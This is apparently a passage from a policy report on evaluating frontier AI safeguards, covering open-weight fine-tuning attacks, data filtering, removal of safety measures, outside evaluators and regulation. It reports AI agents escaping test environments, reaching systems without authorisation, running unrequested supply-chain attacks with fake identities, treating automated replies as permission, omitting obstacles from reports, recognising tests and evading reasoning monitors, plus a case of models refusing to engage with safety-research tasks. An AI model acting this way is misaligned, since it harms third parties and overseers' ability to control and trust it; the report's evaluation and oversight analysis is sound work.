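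The assessor therefore has to find out how dangerous the model is after a capable actor has altered it. A requirement might read as follows (the figures are invented):

> A team of ten engineers with $5 million and six months must not be able to bring the model up to the capability threshold for biological weapons, even if they can retrain it and connect it to any tool.

A high refusal rate is no evidence that a model meets this requirement. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b refused 47% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts in one group's test and 61% in another's. When OpenAI trained a copy to stop refusing, the copy refused almost no unsafe requests.

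### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI made that copy before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, while testing how dangerous an attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They played this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods to train one version on biology, with a web browser and expert data, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

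The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold.

| Compared with | Altered gpt-oss in biology | Altered gpt-oss in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | One point better on one of four internal benchmarks, worse on the other three, and similar on SecureBio's tests | No better on any test |
| Other open-weight models | Usually the best, often by a small margin | Not compared |
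| Human experts | Better at written questions about biological threats, worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols | No measured baseline |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either domain, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI then published the weights.

The study is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it has limits. The team didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they already were and overestimated what gpt-oss added. But the team also used small training sets and simple tools. An attacker with more data and better tools, or one who put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than the team did.

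The cybersecurity result is also unlikely to hold for newer models. In the simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy tool use, and developers have since worked hard on both. An assessor of a 2026 open-weight model would need to repeat the study.

A safety case for a closed model can expire after a year, when the developer tests the model again and withdraws it if necessary. Released weights can't be withdrawn, so people may still be using gpt-oss in 2030, with that year's training methods and tools. The developer of an open-weight model therefore needs a safety margin that allows for future improvements in those methods and tools, but Wallace and colleagues don't propose a size for it.

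They do warn against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of small advances could bring open-weight models to High or Critical.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If an attacker can remove a model's refusals, a developer can instead try to ensure that the model has little dangerous knowledge to reveal. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A program searched every training document for terms linked to biological threats. The strictest filter dropped any document with at least two such terms, which removed about 8% of the main training set. A gentler filter used a classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones.

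The team measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons. It first removed questions that models could answer by guesswork, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. On the hardest version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtering didn't noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge to the filtered models by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within several hundred steps. Retraining on harmless text is enough to make some of them fail, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

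O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, since an attacker who can run that many could run more for little extra money. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. The public question set and its documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and text about real weapons would probably be harder to assemble.

Filtering has other limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in front of the model. Another safeguard, circuit breaking, helped with this by disrupting how the model processes such material. But no combination of safeguards held when the testers both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text.
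- The models were small and had no training as assistants. Multiple-choice questions measure knowledge of facts, not the ability to guide someone through a project.
- The method seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abuse. It may also suit cybersecurity badly, because much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming skill.

Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology sources when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced. A developer that claims to have filtered its data should therefore report how much of the targeted knowledge remains in the model after retraining, as well as how many documents it removed.

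### Tech Against Terrorism's tests

Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, a London organisation that has tested models with and without their safeguards. In its pilot, described in its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, the organisation put simple questions to 27 leading models, and about a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help. Open-weight models whose safeguards had been removed complied with almost every request.

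The National reported on a larger round of testing in October 2026, which covered 134 models and 627 requests that a terrorist planning an attack would need answered. Eighty-one models gave a complete answer and another 51 gave useful advice. Only two passed, both provisionally. All 13 altered copies, known as "abliterated" models, failed. The researchers also found that people could remove the safety measures from leading models within three days.

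The count of 132 failures out of 134 depends heavily on the definition of failure. From The National's account, a model seems to have failed if it gave usable help even once. If a model gives usable help on 1 request in 200, at random, it has about a 96% chance of doing so at least once over 627 requests (1 − 0.995^627). It would then be counted as a failure, as would a model that helped with every request.

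By this measure the altered copies look hardly worse than the ordinary models, since nearly all of both failed. The pilot's response rates are more informative. The leading models helped with about a third of requests, while the altered copies helped with almost all of them.

The October test also measured how much a user's stated purpose affected the answers. Users who declared terrorist intent got a usable response just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for users who said they were safety researchers. An assessor who uses only openly malicious requests would therefore considerably overestimate how well the safeguards work.

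Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to filter hazardous knowledge from training data, measure before release how hard it is to strip each model's safeguards, and publish the result. It also wants companies that host models to keep altered copies that fail an independent test out of search results and to require verified identity for access. This would make the copies harder for casual users to find but wouldn't remove copies people already have. The organisation also recommends that developers not release any model that fails a common test. If that test used the October measure, almost no model could be released, so the pass mark would need more thought.

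### Whether to publish the weights

The strongest reason for caution about publishing a model's weights is that publication is permanent. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's statement that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". A company that wrongly keeps a model closed can still publish the weights later. Open-weight models also tend to trail closed ones by only six to twelve months, so a dangerous ability in a closed model may soon be available without safeguards.

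The case for publishing a model is that outsiders can examine and improve their own copy. According to the same passage of the report, researchers around the world can find and fix flaws in models they could never afford to build. O'Brien and colleagues released their own models for this purpose. Openness also keeps a few companies from controlling who may use the technology. Security teams benefit too, since a closed model's classifiers may block legitimate defensive work, and some teams can't send confidential code to an outside company.

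These benefits are large for models well below the capability thresholds, and the risk from publishing such models is small. The developer of a model near a threshold could first offer it as a closed service and watch how people misuse it. Researchers would wait some months longer for the weights, but the developer would get evidence it could not have collected before release. Publishing the weights of a model like the public assistant, which is over the threshold without its safeguards, would mean accepting the full risk of the unguarded model.

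### When nobody asked for the harm

In all the cases discussed so far, a person wants to cause harm and the model helps. But in July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a breach by autonomous AI agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity tests. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its own tests.

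Refusals and identity checks do little to stop a model from acting outside its instructions, because the user is legitimate and the request may be harmless. The evaluator has to find out whether the model stays within the scope people authorised, whether the barriers around it contain it if it doesn't, and whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Evaluators can't easily test whether a model stays within its instructions unless those instructions are precise. In July, UK AISI ran seven models through simulated networks 122 times. The instructions named the networks the models could attack and several systems they could not. According to OpenAI, the institute also gave the agents live internet access to download tools, but didn't specify what uses were allowed. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. The institute considers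 the missing instruction a possible contributing cause. A model that ignores a clear limit is more worrying than one that was never given the limit, so evaluators should test with both loosely and strictly worded instructions.

### GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks

UK AISI did this in its next test, which used a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that other programs depend on. Nobody had asked Astra for such an attack, and the software it attacked was outside the scope of its task. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, posted comments disputing accurate security reviews and delivered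 malicious code to open-source projects.

According to Help Net Security, the institute then tightened its instructions and authorised Astra to act only on a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions can't explain all of the behaviour.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is therefore a safeguard only if a person is there to refuse.

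The 29.2% measures what the model tends to do when nothing stops it, much as a capability test measures what it can do without safeguards. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block this activity, and all the targets were simulated, so the figure does not estimate how often the released product would attack something.

OpenAI's own testing seemed to show the opposite trend. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The test recreated the Hugging Face incident and ran without the standard safeguards, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*.

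| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target in a test based on the Hugging Face incident | 48% | 0% |
| UK AISI: completed an unrequested, simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both results can be right, because they come from different situations. OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face incident when it prepared Astra, and may have corrected that particular failure without making the model more careful in general. Socket points out that OpenAI's system card mentioned independent tests in which Astra attempted supply-chain attacks, but the launch announcement did not. Someone who read only the announcement would have concluded that the problem was solved.

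UK AISI considers past incidents useful for designing tests, but stresses that evaluators also need to find failures that no earlier model has shown. It calls this an urgent and open technical question. An assessor should therefore give little weight to a score of zero on a test built around a known incident.

### Whether containment holds

A developer can reduce the harm from a model that acts outside its instructions by monitoring it and running it in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to real systems. UK AISI thinks these measures may be needed in addition to OpenAI's standard safeguards, but warns that they could become less reliable as models get better at escaping.

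In some containment failures, the model has no barrier to break through. Anthropic's models reached real organisations after a misconfiguration left another company's test environment connected to the internet. UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its July test. Evaluators should record whether a model broke through a barrier or met none, because a broken barrier calls for a stronger sandbox, while a missing one calls for better checks before the test starts.

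On 1 October, UK AISI published an account of security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. It ran a later test with the internet off, but still made a mistake in the set-up. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models began with more access to the simulated company network than the researchers had intended. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. With models this capable, the evaluator's own systems need the same adversarial testing as the product's safeguards.

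A commentator quoted by IT Brief UK recommends blocking agents' internet access except for tasks that need it, and monitoring agents in real time. But a model without internet access is less useful, and tests of it are less realistic.

### Models that recognise a test

UK AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its Astra result. The model may have noticed signs that its surroundings weren't real and acted differently because of them.

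Suppose a model oversteps in 10% of real tasks and of tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 2% of tests it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 3.6% (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10%), about a third of the true figure. Tests can also overstate the rate, because a model that treats its surroundings as a game may attack more freely than it would on real systems. The 29.2% figure may be too high for this reason. The institute reviewed the transcripts alongside earlier incidents and concluded that Astra could possibly attempt such behaviour outside a simulation.

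Evaluators can compare runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Incidents on real systems are therefore valuable evidence.

A test that finds no misbehavior can also be hard to interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, both from Anthropic, frequently refused to engage with the work. A refusal is much better than sabotage, but it doesn't show what the model would have done if it had taken part.

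### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned update to GPT-6 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the type of work it had done. OpenAI thus treated the model's own conduct as sufficient reason not to release it, whether or not criminals could misuse it.

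OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the main findings of its system card. On most tests of whether the model follows its users' intentions, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, it showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found that the model had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted its refusals in response.

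The omitted obstacles are awkward for OpenAI, because poor reporting to users was one of its two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may still report better than that model did, since the system card compares it only with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI has not published a pass mark for scope or reporting, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met a standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. GPT-6.2 Astra also recognizes tests more often, which makes a result of "about as well as before" less reassuring.

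OpenAI described the new model's safeguards as its strongest yet, and said they address unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people. An assessor would have to judge the release mainly on those safeguards, since the model's behaviour in tests had not clearly improved.

### Safety cases for training runs

The Hugging Face breach came from an internal test, so a review just before public release would have been too late to prevent it. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case, the structured argument a developer would otherwise prepare for a release, before a training run continues.

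Such a case would differ from the one for the public assistant. Because hardly any outside users are involved, its main claims would be that the model can't leave its environment, that monitors would catch an attempt, and that staff could stop the run in time. The model also keeps changing, so evidence from one week may not apply the next. The developer would have to set points at which it retests the model and state which results would stop the run.

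Containment is especially demanding because a model may try to escape many times. Suppose a training run consists of 10 million separate tasks, and the model tries to escape its sandbox in 1 of every 100,000, for a total of 100 attempts. If the sandbox has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, there is still a 63% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.99^100).

OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Bloomberg reported that the company later paused training of its most capable models again, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. If OpenAI had published a safety case in August, outsiders could have checked whether the company had assumed the models could safely keep that access, and on what evidence.

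## Having outsiders test the safeguards and report the results

When a company publishes a safety case, outsiders can look for gaps in the reasoning, but they have to take the test results on trust unless someone independent has checked them. Outside testers can attack the safeguards themselves. Auditors can check whether the company does what it promised, for instance by comparing its patching records with the deadline it set. Reviewers can judge whether the evidence supports the company's argument.

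Outside reviewers can find weak arguments in a developer's report without using the model, though finding new jailbreaks requires testing it. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with models automating research and development. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic cited a survey on model use that had problems with its sample size and framing. METR still held this view after accounting for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) published both versions of the review and explained how they differ.

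### What a tester needs

Suppose an outside team agrees to test the public assistant. The developer can weaken the team's conclusion by leaving out any of five things.

| What the team needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The version that will ship, with its tools, settings and safeguards | The result applies to a different product |
| The same model without safeguards | The team can't tell whether a poor answer comes from the safeguards or from ignorance |
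| Information about how the safeguards work | An attack may fail only because the team knew less than a well-informed attacker would |
| Enough time | Finding no jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists |
| Freedom to publish | Readers can't tell whether they are seeing all the results or only the good ones |

The sample requirement for the assistant depends on the second item, because a team with only the guarded version has nothing to grade the answers against.

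A developer can unintentionally give testers the wrong version of a model. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside groups early checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model taken before release. Refusals can change in later training, as they did with Beam, so test results from a checkpoint may be out of date by launch. SecureBio asks for a snapshot as close as possible to the finished product and another without safety filters or safety training. If it considers its access insufficient, it says so in its public report.

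A report of "no jailbreak found" is hard to interpret without knowing how long the testers searched. Suppose a skilled tester needs 30 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and is equally likely to succeed in any hour of searching. She has a 41% chance of finding it in a two-day visit of 16 working hours, and an over 99% chance in four weeks. She would therefore probably find nothing in the two-day visit, even though the safeguards are weak.

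The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) nearly made this kind of mistake when it tested ChatGPT agent in 2025. Its experts found two security flaws that they at first thought no attacker could use. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the experts then combined the flaws with another kind of attack and got past the product's protections about half the time.

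Restrictions on publishing can make serious weaknesses look rarer than they are, even if every published report is accurate. Suppose outsiders run 100 tests across the industry and half find a serious weakness. If developers block 40 of those 50 reports, the public sees 60 reports, and only 10 of them (17%) describe a serious weakness.

### Who does this work now

UK AISI has been building its testing team since November 2023. As a government body, it can use national security expertise that private groups lack. But its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the science is too young for an outside test to certify that a system is safe. The institute's findings don't bind developers. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the differences between the institute's methods and CAISI's.

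Both institutes test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so a developer can refuse. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although they had worked together before.

FAR.AI ran its leaderboard tests on models already on the market. A group that works this way can choose which models to test and when, but attackers will already have had a chance to find the same weaknesses. It also can't compare a model with a version that has no safeguards unless the developer supplies one.

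SecureBio tests models before release. It asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money from others, and refuses any payment that depends on the result.

METR increasingly examines whole companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers let it study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they monitored AI use inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose in the public version. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, so the schedule doesn't depend on any company's launch date.

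### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to do the same. The two companies have since gone about it quite differently.

Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the access its own risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published on 15 October. Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

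METR is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It has the least freedom even though its work bears most directly on a product like the public assistant. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more rights after the review.

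OpenAI had already tried a small version of the idea. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and the research group Redwood Research each sent one person to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI later told the two groups that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

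On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models deceive their developers, Transluce builds tools for examining AI behaviour, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside models.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Assignment | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, for four months, examine whether models covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can withhold information and chooses which staff the team may interview |
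| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second, broader study awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

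The terms contain some protections. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it essential that the team can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo can publish what an employee tells the team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can report it if OpenAI refuses to confirm. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, also sets out the conditions under which Transluce's staff will work.

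Critics say this is not the access Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual members of each team. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, which would show what employees tell each other. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

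Three fired OpenAI safety employees also accused the company of retreating from the pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) concludes that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

The critics are right that a few weeks of work with pre-approved colleagues isn't employee-like access. The pilots are limited just as much by their subjects. They cover how models behave during training and inside OpenAI, so they won't show whether the safeguards on a public product stop a novice who wants a weapon. thezvi adds that none of the pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is an auditor's job.

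### What a report should contain

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. It provides a checklist and a three-page template, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The standard covers how clearly a developer reports a test, not how good the test was.

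Only one item on the checklist directly concerns safeguards. It says the report should specify which safeguards were active during testing and how testers adapted to them. STREAM doesn't cover red-teaming, so a company could satisfy every item without reporting how long its safeguards withstood an attack. The last column of the table lists suggested ways to extend each heading.

| STREAM heading | What STREAM asks for | What a safeguard report should add |
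|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model, and results that would establish or rule out the capability | The attacker's skill, money and time |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, and how graders worked | How many harmful answers the grader missed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, active safeguards and methods for drawing out its abilities | Which safeguards testers attacked together, and for how many hours |
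| Performance | Averages or maximums, uncertainty and number of runs | Harmful requests fulfilled over time, and legitimate ones blocked |
| Baseline | Human scores or another comparison | The same model without safeguards |
| Interpretation | Conclusions, what would disprove them, time allowed to interpret results before release, and notable disagreements | Which changes to the product would make the result out of date |

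STREAM's request to report disagreements would be useful for safeguards without any changes to the request. To meet it, OpenAI could have disclosed whether its advisory group was divided over releasing GPT-6 Astra.

A second standard, AEF-1, which SecureBio developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, sets rules for evaluators. They must seek sufficient access, limit conflicts of interest, keep control of their analysis, describe their methods openly and protect sensitive information. SecureBio lets a developer read its report in advance and identify confidential business information, but not remove an unfavourable result. It also discloses whether any redaction materially affects the conclusion. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

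SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 by keeping some test questions to itself. If a model does much better on the questions SecureBio runs for developers than on the private ones, the developer may have trained the model on the test. SecureBio emphasizes independent publication, but it is in Anthropic's lowest tier, where Anthropic must approve publication and could block it altogether.

Even two well-reported results may not mean the same thing. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* describes a 2026 group of evaluators from China, the EU, the UK and the US working on this problem. It starts from the premise that two findings can be compared on task performance without supporting the same conclusion about safeguards or biological risk.

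Suppose two models each answer 30 of 100 difficult virology questions correctly. The first had its safeguards on and refused the other 70, while the second had no safeguards and got the other 70 wrong. The scores are identical, but someone with a jailbreak may be able to get all the correct answers from the first model and probably far fewer from the second. Scores can also mislead because reports don't always specify which reasoning effort the testers used, and a model may score differently at "high" and "max".

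The group plans a shared reporting template and an exercise in which each member decides how to respond to the same finding. If one member would release the model and another would not, the exercise should show whether they disagree about the evidence, the threat or how much risk is acceptable. The group can use only public information, so it can't examine the confidential tests on which many release decisions depend. It also keeps its membership list private.

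### Conflicts of interest, short deadlines and secrecy

Anthropic is paying one of its embedded evaluators, Faculty, which is the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could therefore lose other business if Faculty's findings embarrassed Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should do no other significant business with the companies they assess. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

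Separate funding solves only part of the problem, because a non-profit with its own money still needs the developer to let it in and may soften its criticism to get invited back. Evaluators can reduce this pressure by publishing both the terms they asked for and the terms they got, so that restricting access does some harm to a developer's reputation. But as long as access is voluntary, a developer can still refuse every evaluator.

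Better planning can prevent some short deadlines. UK AISI described a system where automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Worrying results lead to one or two weeks of manual testing and then, if necessary, several weeks of expert red-teaming. This saves time, but if the quick tests miss a danger, they won't trigger the slower ones, and the institute considers it an open question how often that happens. A developer that already knows its model is over a capability threshold should schedule the slower tests from the start.

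Outsiders also need enough people to read the material they receive. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack was first offered two days on site and ended up with six. Mother Jones reports that the team had so much material that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a biological red team has good reason to withhold its most dangerous questions and any working jailbreak. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer give these details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. For the public assistant, the institute could confirm that the 200 harmful requests represent the threat without publishing any of them. Readers would still have to trust the institute, but they would no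 longer be relying on the company alone.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and they worry that evaluators might take what they learn to a rival. Evaluators can partly address this concern with good security. METR (2026), for example, commissions security tests and audits at least once a year. But information that a company considers a trade secret can also be evidence about risk, so the two sides will sometimes disagree about what to redact. METR can make such disagreements public under its agreement with Anthropic. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions, so readers of their summary could not judge how much was missing.

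## Setting common standards among governments, civil society and industry

An outside tester can find that a novice needs 40 hours to get past the public assistant's safeguards, but each company currently decides for itself whether 40 hours is long enough. A common standard would set one requirement for all of them. Writing one means deciding how much risk to accept, what evidence shows that a product stays within that limit, and who checks the evidence and acts on it.

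### Who should decide what

| | How much risk to accept | What evidence counts | Who checks and enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Choose a limit and answer for it to voters | Share intelligence about attackers and hold secret test questions | Inspect, penalise and restrict products |
| Companies | Show what a stricter limit would cost users | Supply models, usage data and knowledge of the safeguards | Give testers access and fix what they find |
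| Researchers | Estimate what each possible limit would mean in practice | Design tests and measure their errors | Carry out tests and audits |
| Affected publics | Explain which harms and benefits matter most to them | Report misuse and wrongful blocks that tests miss | Report incidents and object to weak enforcement |

Companies know most about their own safeguards, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how many other people's lives to put at risk. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, concludes that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable requires inclusive public discussion. In practice, companies still make these decisions, and campaigners for AI "red lines" want governments to make them instead.

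Researchers have a stronger claim to lead on evidence, though companies are also developing test methods through the Forum. Neither group can simply copy an existing standard because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, most international AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and cover systems with one narrow task.

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues for independent evaluators backed by government incentives. The US government could require an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys, and offer legal protection to developers that submit to testing and fix any problems found. Virginia is studying a milder version, in which companies could volunteer to be checked by expert bodies and earn a seal of approval.

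Jackson and colleagues describe the technical and governance questions in risk modelling as tightly coupled. The assistant, for example, can pass the risk limit on a mid-range estimate and fail on a cautious one. This seemingly statistical choice between estimates determines how much danger the public faces, so whoever sets the limit should also decide how to treat uncertainty.

### The EU Code of Practice

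The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to do so. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including companies, academics and civil society groups. People could object to successive drafts through a survey, workshops for providers and working groups. The drafters also reported to the member states' representatives and the European Parliament.

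Companies can choose to sign the Code as a way to show that they meet their obligations under the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories, while xAI signed only the part on safety and security. Meta is not on the list, so it has to show compliance in some other way. The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since August 2026.

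The rules on accepting risk are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. For dangers such as biological weapons, a signatory has to:

- define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached
- explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and justify that method
- leave a safety margin for later gains in capability, tests that miss abilities, and safeguards that attackers get past
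- go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable, and otherwise restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

The chapter sets no acceptable probability of an attack. The assistant's developer could choose 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, or use capability tiers with no probability. But it would have to justify that choice to the Commission's AI Office in a report that also lists the conditions under which the justification would fail. The report must compare the risk with safeguards to the risk from the model's full abilities, and include at least five random samples from each relevant test. The AI Office normally receives the report by release day, without redactions except where national security law requires them. Companies must usually update the report every six months for their most capable models.

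This is much more than outsiders can see today, but the company still writes its own limit. LexisNexis reported that the third draft of the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, in March 2025, removed key performance indicators and asked providers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the responsible commissioner, argued that once the Act classes a model as posing systemic risk, the drafters shouldn't narrow the list of risks further by severity. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported that businesses asked to delay enforcement and that the Commission refused at that point.

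CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the finished chapter went far beyond industry practice and could improve safety if enough companies adopted it. But some of its terms remain vague. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the word. The chapter also exempts a model from its security rules if a more capable one is already free to download. This makes sense as a policy on theft, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but it means one company's release can lower another's security obligations.

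Enforcement also depends on enough experts. The chairs who led the drafting supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole implementation team to 200. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training computation exceeds a fixed threshold, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models could exceed that threshold within a few years.

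### State laws and the White House accord

American states have gone further than the EU on outside checks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the requirements for audits and a safety framework begin only in January 2028.

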